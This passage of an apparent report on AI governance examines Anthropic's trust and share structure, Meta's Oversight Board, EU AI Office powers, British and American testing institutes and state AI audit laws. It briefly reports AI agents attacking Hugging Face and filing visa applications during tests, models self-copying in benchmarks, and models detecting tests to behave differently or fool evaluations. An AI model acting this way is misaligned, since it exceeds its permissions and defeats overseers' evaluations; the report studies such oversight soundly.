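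Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so nobody at the company can simply dismiss one. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than one for AI safety.

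The trust also left a seat on the company's board empty for months. In early October it was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and not been replaced, so three trust appointees sat with three other directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive breaks ties. Amodei would therefore have won a vote that split along those lines, although the trust formally controlled a majority of seats. Spinoza had his supreme council begin every meeting by asking whether any syndic's place was vacant, and a similar rule would have been useful here.

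*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who worked on the trust's design, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust against the trustees' wishes. It presents this as a safeguard for investors in case the trustees went astray. The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company's commitment mattered more.

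This is a kind of second-order oversight, and there is a reasonable case for it, since trustees who choose one another might otherwise become a group that nobody could correct. But the terms are hard for outsiders to assess. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

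### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts its own proceeds at about $117 billion. Before the listing it divided its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
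| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust kept its main power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove most of the board. The larger change is the founders' share, which decides the election of the remaining directors and almost everything else put to a shareholder vote. The founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they cannot reach a majority, the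 share follows the public's vote. It lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

This changes who can override the trust. In June, Fortune still described the override as a power of the investors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the power to correct the trustees has moved from outside investors towards the founders and employees of the company the trustees oversee. That should reassure anyone who feared that investors would abolish the trust to make more money. But the trust would be least secure when acting against popular founders with loyal staff, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly staff can unite.

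Oversight by an independent trust also allows Anthropic to be less independent elsewhere. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from some ordinary requirements, including an independent committee for nominating directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board does, however, have a safety and risk committee, whose two members are not company executives.

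The listing may also make it easier to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and under Delaware law only its shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. To do so in an unlisted company, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. A charity or a concerned billionaire could therefore buy enough shares to sue, though a court would probably give the directors considerable latitude in how they balanced profit against the mission.

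The trust itself might have to answer to a court. Delaware's corporate code treats anyone with the right to elect a majority of directors at its own discretion as a controlling stockholder, who owes duties to the company and all its shareholders. The Legal 500's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds That “Transaction-Specific Control” Has No Place* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling that such a stockholder cannot escape those duties by arguing that it did not control a particular deal. The case did not involve Anthropic, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the definition to a trust with no financial stake. If it did, investors would gain a way to hold the trustees to account, but the wider public, which the trust exists to benefit, would not.

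### The rewritten safety policy

The trust faced a test in February 2026, before it controlled most of the board, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or deploy more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards. The new version largely dropped this promise. According to Just Security, the company's chief scientist said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

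Earlier versions of the policy said that the board had to approve any change "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees therefore had to be consulted but could not veto a change. They had also appointed too few directors to outvote the others, and gained a majority only seven weeks later. There is little public evidence of what they advised or whether they objected.

The trustees may have agreed with the change. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer, and disinterested trustees could accept that argument in good faith. But a promise to stop is most useful when the company has most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise after the expected losses had grown. Spinoza would have said that Anthropic had kept the power to cancel its promise. Anthropic could have added a single sentence to the policy requiring the trust's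 consent, which would have allowed the trust to make cancellation harder.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot decide

Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020. Users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a small number and publishes reasoned decisions. Its ruling on whether a post stays up binds Meta, unless obeying would break the law. Everything else, including any recommendation to change a rule or how Meta enforces it, is advice that Meta must answer in public but may reject.

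A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's orders and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend him, which would have cut him off from his followers.

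The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026). By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave a similar figure of 74%, but for "implementation or progress", which is a generous category. An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 lists 73 recommendations on policy and enforcement. Meta had completed 13 of them, was still working on 47, classed 12 as long-term, and planned no further updates on the remaining one. These lists leave out recommendations that Meta had finished with earlier, so they do not contradict the higher figure, but they show how much of the "progress" at any given time is unfinished.

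Users post billions of items a day and the Oversight Board has decided a few hundred cases, so even full compliance by Meta would directly affect very few posts. The board's decisions matter mainly when they lead Meta to change how it treats similar posts, but its role in those changes is mostly advisory.

The board is funded through a trust, and Meta cannot take back money it has paid in. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision on content, so individual members have good security of tenure. The board as a whole is less secure because, as a founding member acknowledges in Just Security, Meta remains the only contributor. When the money runs out, the board will have to rely on Meta to provide more.

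### When Meta changed its own rules

On 7 January 2025 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write notes on misleading posts instead. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and cut back automatic enforcement against less serious violations. It had asked the board for formal opinions on other policy questions, but it did not wait for one on these changes.

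The board welcomed part of the announcement that day, because it had its own doubts about the fact-checking system. It was more critical in April, when it issued a group of decisions under the new rules. It said Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing to show that it had first examined their effects on human rights. The board ordered Meta to remove some anti-migrant posts from the British riots of 2024. It also made 17 recommendations, including that Meta examine those effects, but it could not suspend the new rules or restore the old ones.

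Meta submits to the Oversight Board's decisions on how its rules apply, but keeps the right to write those rules. Hobbes gave his sovereign the same position, since the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him. The board also relies on international human rights law, which Zuckerberg cannot amend, so it can criticise Meta's rules as well as apply them. Meta does not have to act on that criticism, even when the board cites international law.

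Meta has kept the board going since then. In May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company would fund the board through 2028 and continue to refer difficult cases to it. Meta did not disclose the amount. Quartz (2026) reported that an earlier commitment had been at least $30 million a year for three years, and that part of the money for 2028 had yet to arrive while discussions about the board's future continued. One possibility was that the board would also work for other organisations. More funders would make it less dependent on Meta, though each new company would presumably negotiate its own list of binding decisions.

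### The argument over company-made overseers

Supporters of these bodies point out that legislation is slow. Yoshino and Lemos argue that new laws tend to deal with a technology that companies have already replaced. A company can create an overseer within months and give it information that no outsider sees. OpenAI's executives brief Kolter's committee on safety tests before major releases, and Anthropic must notify its trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The company can also appoint people who understand the information they receive.

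The strongest objection to this arrangement is that the company controls it. Its executives prepare the briefings, and the secrecy that makes them willing to share information also prevents outsiders from learning whether the overseers objected. Meta's board is much more open because it publishes its reasons, but the posts it reviews are usually public already. A body that reviews unreleased models could still publish how often it has asked for a delay, without revealing technical details, but OpenAI's committee does not publish this figure.

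Opponents say that whoever creates an overseer can rewrite its terms, and all three cases offer plenty of support for this. OpenAI's board lost most of its members after it used its main power. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a controlling vote before outsiders could buy shares, although shareholders had to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta changed the rules that its Oversight Board applies.

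Defenders can fairly answer that founders can make some commitments that they cannot easily undo. Meta cannot recover the money it has paid into the trust, and OpenAI cannot quietly abandon its agreement with two attorneys general. Meta may also have kept obeying the board's binding decisions because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But most of the commitments that have lasted cost little, like the English councils' payments to tenants. The agreement with the attorneys general is the one that could become very expensive for a company, and OpenAI accepted it from officials who could otherwise have taken it to court.

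### Is board independence a legal fiction?

All three companies call their overseers independent. Resnick argues in *The Independence Illusion* that the law's idea of an independent director was never meant to work. A director may have no job, contract or family tie with the company, but rarely gets a seat without its managers' approval and moves in the same circles as they do. Disclosure rules cannot fix this, because the dependence comes from how companies select directors.

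Resnick supports this with decisions of the Delaware courts. The payments company Block bought a struggling music service from a friend of its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, for $300 million. The judge called the deal terrible by all accounts but dismissed a lawsuit over it, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, the state's supreme court doubted a director's independence because she and her husband co-owned an aeroplane with the person whose conduct was in question. Resnick concludes that judges decide by impression which ties compromise a director's independence.

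A 2026 ruling on Cloudflare, an internet company, partly supports him. Its founders were about to lose their voting majority, and a committee of three directors, all declared independent, approved a plan to preserve their control. One member had attended a founder's wedding and spent Thanksgiving with him, and another had stayed at his home in Lisbon. The committee held 18 meetings and kept hundreds of pages of minutes, but its members also exchanged self-deleting messages. The judge temporarily blocked the plan because the committee had probably not acted in good faith, as The National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* explains. The directors' formal independence therefore meant little, though an outside court was able to look beyond it.

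The argument from selection also applies to the bodies in this section. Anthropic chose the first trustees and Meta chose the first members of its Oversight Board, and people who pick their own successors tend to pick people like themselves. The bodies' dependence on the companies should lessen as those first members leave, but it probably won't disappear.

OpenAI's old board is a difficult case for Resnick. Its three outside directors held no shares in the company and knew Altman well enough to have strong social reasons not to act against him, but they and Sutskever dismissed him. They acted independently until the staff, the investors and Microsoft forced them to choose between taking him back and losing the company.

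## Public oversight of AI: the EU AI Office and the institutes without powers

Companies cannot rewrite the European Union's AI Act, as they can the rules of an overseer they created. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to question and fine the companies that make the most capable AI models, to test those models, and to take them off the European market. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Britain and the United States have institutes that also test models, but mostly with the companies' agreement. In October 2026 President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force", which is led by senior officials but has no announced powers of its own.

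### What the Commission can do

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. Their makers must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that these stricter rules apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that the Commission can extend them to models trained with fewer.

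Four articles of the Act contain the main powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary | It must first consult the member states' AI Board, and must either lack information or be investigating a systemic risk |
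| 93 | Tell a company to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk requires serious concerns from an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine a company that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure under Article 93 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, so it does not have to wait for harm.

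No AI company can switch these powers off, so they are an independent power of resistance. But a recall only keeps a model from European customers. After withdrawing a model from Europe, a company could still run tests on it like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

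### Questions, but no penalties yet

The Office started by sending questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

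According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The AI Act lets companies ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though any answer they give must be truthful. Companies probably still had to answer these letters, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model.

On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission also requested information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A month after the spokesman's statement, it was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not announced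 any breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Office sent these two companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She described investigations as a possible next step.

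So by early November the Commission had used only the first of its four powers. Three months is too short to conclude that it will never use the others, and no company is known to have refused it anything. On 2 December the Office gained another task, when a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect. National authorities share enforcement, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can also enforce this ban in court without waiting for the Office to act.

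### Who checks the Office

The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, and the legal powers belong to the Commission. The Office's head is a Commission official, whom it can move to another post. Several other bodies can question or correct what the Commission does, but few can force it to do anything:

| Body | What it can compel | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board, with one representative from each member state | Consultation before the Commission evaluates a model | Order or veto an evaluation |
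| Scientific panel of 60 experts | Nothing, though it can send a formal alert about a dangerous model | Make the Commission act on the alert |
| European Parliament | The resignation of the whole Commission, by a two-thirds vote | Reverse a single decision or dismiss the head of the Office |
| European Ombudsman | Access to files and a reasoned reply | Order the Commission to change its conduct |
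| Court of Justice | The cancellation of an unlawful decision, or a lower or higher fine | Open a case on its own initiative |

Parliament's power to remove the Commission is nearly as blunt as Fichte's interdict. Using it would stop work on every other subject too, so Parliament is unlikely to do so over one AI model. It has a more practical power over delegated acts, the detailed rules the Commission writes under the Act, for example to change the threshold for the stricter group of models. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such a rule or take away the Commission's authority to write more, but neither can use this power to make the Office open an investigation.

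The Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. If the Office failed to act on a complaint for a year, the Ombudsman could inspect the file, recommend a remedy and report to Parliament if the Office refused it. Like the English ombudsman who dealt with Leicester's council, she relies on the bodies she investigates to comply voluntarily.

The Court of Justice has the strongest check on the Office, but companies are best placed to use it, so it guards against too much enforcement better than too little. Novelli and colleagues expect makers of smaller models to challenge the Commission when it puts them in the stricter group, which they think would protect against mistakes but also let rich companies delay the rules. Amazon and the retailer Zalando brought such challenges over a similar classification under another EU law. A member of the public who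 thinks the Commission should have recalled a model would usually have no right to sue, because the Commission's decision would not have been addressed to them.

Advisory checks sometimes work if they have outside backing. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to the Commission's proposed regulation on the right to strike. The Commission could have kept the proposal, but withdrew it. It cited a lack of support among governments and did not accept the parliaments' objection, as Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

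### Should the Office be more independent?

Novelli and colleagues compare three ways to organise AI regulation in the EU. The Commission could do everything itself, a separate agency could do it, or a Commission department could share the work with one or more agencies. They prefer the third, in which the Commission would lose some day-to-day control but still set the overall direction. They also note that most EU agencies keep close ties with the Commission department in their field, so an agency may be less independent than its legal status suggests.

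The case for independence rests partly on the Commission's other jobs. It negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and it wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. An official might recommend recalling an American model while his superiors were negotiating tariffs with the United States. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) reports that American pressure for deregulation has already influenced which parts of the Act the EU prioritizes. He also cites criticism that companies had better access than civil society groups to the drafting of the voluntary code for complying with the Act.

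Supporters of political control can reply that a recall involves more than technical judgement. It could disrupt hospitals and businesses that use the model, and might provoke retaliation against other European industries. Somebody has to weigh these disadvantages against the danger, and voters have at least indirect influence over the Commission through Parliament. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it let the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. EU case law also makes it difficult to give an agency wide discretion, so a fully independent AI regulator would probably need narrow and detailed rules.

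The two positions are easier to reconcile if finding facts and choosing a response are separate tasks. The scientific panel could publish its alerts, and the Commission could be required to explain publicly why it did or did not act on each one. Elected politicians and the commissioners they approve would still make the decision, but they would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly. The Commission could still give a bad reason, but the Ombudsman and Parliament would then have a specific explanation to question.

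### The British institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. A minister created it without an act of Parliament, and it tests new models before release if their makers agree. Rost's second paper credits it with publishing its evaluations and giving away its testing software. By early 2026 it had found that leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that would need a professional with over ten years of experience. In benchmark tests of whether models could copy themselves, success rates exceeded 60%, although the institute thought models were unlikely to do so in the real world under conditions at the time.

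If a company refuses to provide a model, the institute can do nothing about it. It cannot demand documents, require changes or delay a release. No rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public about a refusal, so people may not learn that the arrangement has failed. A bill to make testing compulsory had not passed when Rost wrote.

In February 2025 the government also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on national security, leaving out bias and discrimination. Ministers could do this without asking Parliament because no statute defined the institute's task. They may have had good reasons to narrow it, since a small staff cannot study everything. But when ministers alone decide an institute's remit, it is badly placed to study a risk they would rather ignore.

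Rost rated several arrangements on the same scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. He rated the British institute "adequate" for accountability and "failing" for the ability to correct AI systems, and the EU's law "strained" for accountability and "adequate" for correction. These are one person's judgements, made before the Commission could enforce the Act against general-purpose models, but they suggest that a body can be fairly open about its work and still be unable to act on it. An institute without powers may also find it easier to be open, because companies and their lawyers have less to fear from its findings.

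### The American centre

The American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as an AI safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Companies take part in its testing voluntarily.

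One of the centre's recent findings came from a partnership with Scale AI, which wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes and tested about 30 models on them. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered most of the questions even when they had identified the possible danger. The result is specific and rather worrying, but the centre cannot make a company act on it.

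In August the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has passed a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

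The centre also has little protection from the government. It hired a director in April 2026, and the administration dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of its parent institute temporarily in charge. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, and members of Congress began asking why in August. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* carries these details from the Associated Press.

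The same agency reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says critics worry about the centre's independence and fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an administration may be more willing to pay for tests if it can decide which results to release. The AP's account relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

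### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton became director of national intelligence in August and earlier chaired the commission that regulates American stock markets. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator.

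Clayton's new post lets him coordinate government departments and recommend policy to the president. It carries no announced power to inspect a company, fine it or stop it from releasing a model. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force is to consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing law. Its leaders can also use the powers of their other offices. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, though the president can now dismiss him at will.

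The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide what role the government should play. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate repairs, but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system through which companies can warn the government of hacks and other problems.

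Two days later Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He was speaking partly about Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering whether to require incident reports. Without them, the government has to rely on voluntary pledges and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance on such incidents from the Commerce Department's centre and two security agencies is also voluntary.

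A separate task force at the Justice Department coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI, and is meant to press companies to keep their own safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in cases involving AI. This gives the administration some power over criminals, and possibly over companies. But the officials who would use that power all work for the president, who can also abolish the task force. Congress can question them, as it questioned the centre's silence, but only a new law could give an overseer powers that the White House cannot withdraw.

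### Three proposals for checking public overseers

The hybrid that Novelli and colleagues prefer would protect everyday enforcement from some political pressure while leaving the Commission responsible for it. They want institutions to be robust, meaning able to adapt to shocks without losing their main functions. The design mainly helps with one of the two problems, because the Commission would remain a check on any new agency but would still need a check itself.

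The legal scholar Johann Laux starts instead from distrust. He is mainly concerned with people who oversee individual AI systems, such as a doctor who may reject a computer's diagnosis or an auditor who reviews decisions later. He observes that such people may lack the competence or the motive to do the job properly. He draws on the idea in democratic theory that people can reasonably trust an institution when its rules assume that its members might fail. From this he derives six principles, which apply first of all to public institutions:

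- Overseers should justify their decisions.
- Their mandates should be periodic.
- They should decide collectively.
- No institution should have unlimited competence.
- Those affected should be able to hold overseers to account, including in court.
- Overseers should work transparently.

The Commission does fairly well by these standards, because commissioners serve five-year terms, decide as a group and must defend their decisions in court. It does worse on transparency, because it did not at first say which companies it had questioned. The American centre broke the first and last principles when it stopped publishing reports and did not explain why. The principles give less guidance on who should enforce them, and a government that dislikes distrust can leave them out.

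Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would divide authority more widely. They treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, because these systems now influence what people know and decide, much as large institutions do. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. They propose that all four actors limit one another, with authority spread over several levels as in a federal state. This extends Madison's remedy to AI systems, but Madison expected officials to resist their rivals out of ambition, and an AI system that a company trains and operates has no obvious reason to resist that company.

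### When separate checks fail together

All three proposals assume that if one check misses a problem, another may catch it. Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, disputes this in his paper on cognitive comparability. He gives central banks as an example of checks that work separately. If a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and politicians can still replace him. These other checks still work because legislators and their economists understand enough to judge the bank's results for themselves.

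Rost then imagines an AI system with government authority that is far more capable than any human institution. Its overseers could not follow its explanations, tell whether its answers were good or know when to sanction it. Information, questioning and punishment all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system, so all three would fail without it.

Suppose three oversight bodies review every model, and each misses one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose they all rely on the same evaluation, which a dangerous model can fool 10% of the time. The chance that all three miss it rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 10.7%. A fourth reviewer would lower this only to 10.1%, but would cut the risk by four-fifths if all the mistakes were independent.

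The hybrid model does little about this problem, because an agency and the Commission could both rely on the same faulty test results. Laux's collective decisions have the same weakness if the whole group depends on one report. His periodic mandates are less vulnerable, because an overseer's term ends whether or not anybody understands the AI system. Dividing authority among four actors would help only if each had its own way to examine a model. At present the public, governments and outside experts mostly need the companies' permission or information to do so. Another AI system might understand the model better than they do, but one trained in a similar way could have the same blind spots.

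Rost's argument is about a hypothetical ruler, whereas the AI Office oversees companies whose staff can still answer questions. In his second paper, he looks for the same pattern in existing institutions and finds some signs of it. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and may then behave differently. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. But Rost concedes that his six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The British institute's narrower remit and the American centre's missing reports have political causes, and ministers could do the same to an oversight body that has nothing to do with AI.

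Some checks also require much less understanding of the model than others. A regulator can withdraw a model as a precaution without knowing why it behaves as it does. It can also collect information from people outside the company's safety team, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complainants and businesses that build on the models. Independent auditors might be another source if they ran their own tests. The AI Office can fine a company for hiding an incident even if nobody can explain what the model did. But it still has to learn of the incident, and if Virkkunen is right, the company itself may not know about it.

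## Independent auditors of AI companies and who audits them

No US federal body can make an AI company submit to a safety inspection, so several lawmakers have turned to private auditors, as Gujarat did when its regulator had too few inspectors. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will approve and register AI auditors, but will not require anyone to hire one. Six technology companies have also promised the White House that they will work with outside auditors. Under all these arrangements, companies can choose their own auditors, as they could in accounting when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded to that collapse by creating a board to inspect the accountants, but there is no equivalent yet for AI auditors.

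### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but only Illinois requires an independent audit. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold for the EU's stricter rules.

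Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit therefore mainly tests whether the company does what it promised. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, while one that promised more might fail even if its models were safer.

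The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the audit is annual, and nothing in the Act stops a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a client and expects the client to stay for ten years if satisfied. A harsh report in the first year could cost the auditor $4.5 million in later profits, even though the fee for that report is fixed.

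The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These precautions are understandable, because a stolen model could do great harm, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later what it saw. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. If it means only documents, the auditor can check that the company ran a safety test but cannot repeat the test.

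The auditor gives its report to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act doesn't give the auditor a way to report directly to either office, so if the company redacted the most serious finding, officials might not know to ask about it.

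An auditor who finds a serious breach cannot delay a model's release. The attorney general can sue the company for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports.

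OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Rewind 93.5 lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. The companies' support suggests that neither expected the audits to threaten its business. It does not show that they wrote the law to suit themselves, since a company that already hires outside evaluators has a good reason to want its rivals to bear the same expense.

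The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but does not specify who decides whether they do. Unlike accounting, AI safety does not yet have an accepted set of standards. The fines apply to developers, not auditors. If an auditor did careless work, the attorney general could perhaps argue that the company had failed to obtain a proper audit, but that would punish the company for its auditor's mistake.

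### California's approved auditors

California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that allow the state to approve AI auditors and revoke their approval, powers that Illinois left out.

SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their staff, tests and methods. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result, and the companies must have no control over the auditors' conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity. Approved organisations must send the agency and the legislature a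 yearly summary of their methods and of any funding changes that affect their independence.

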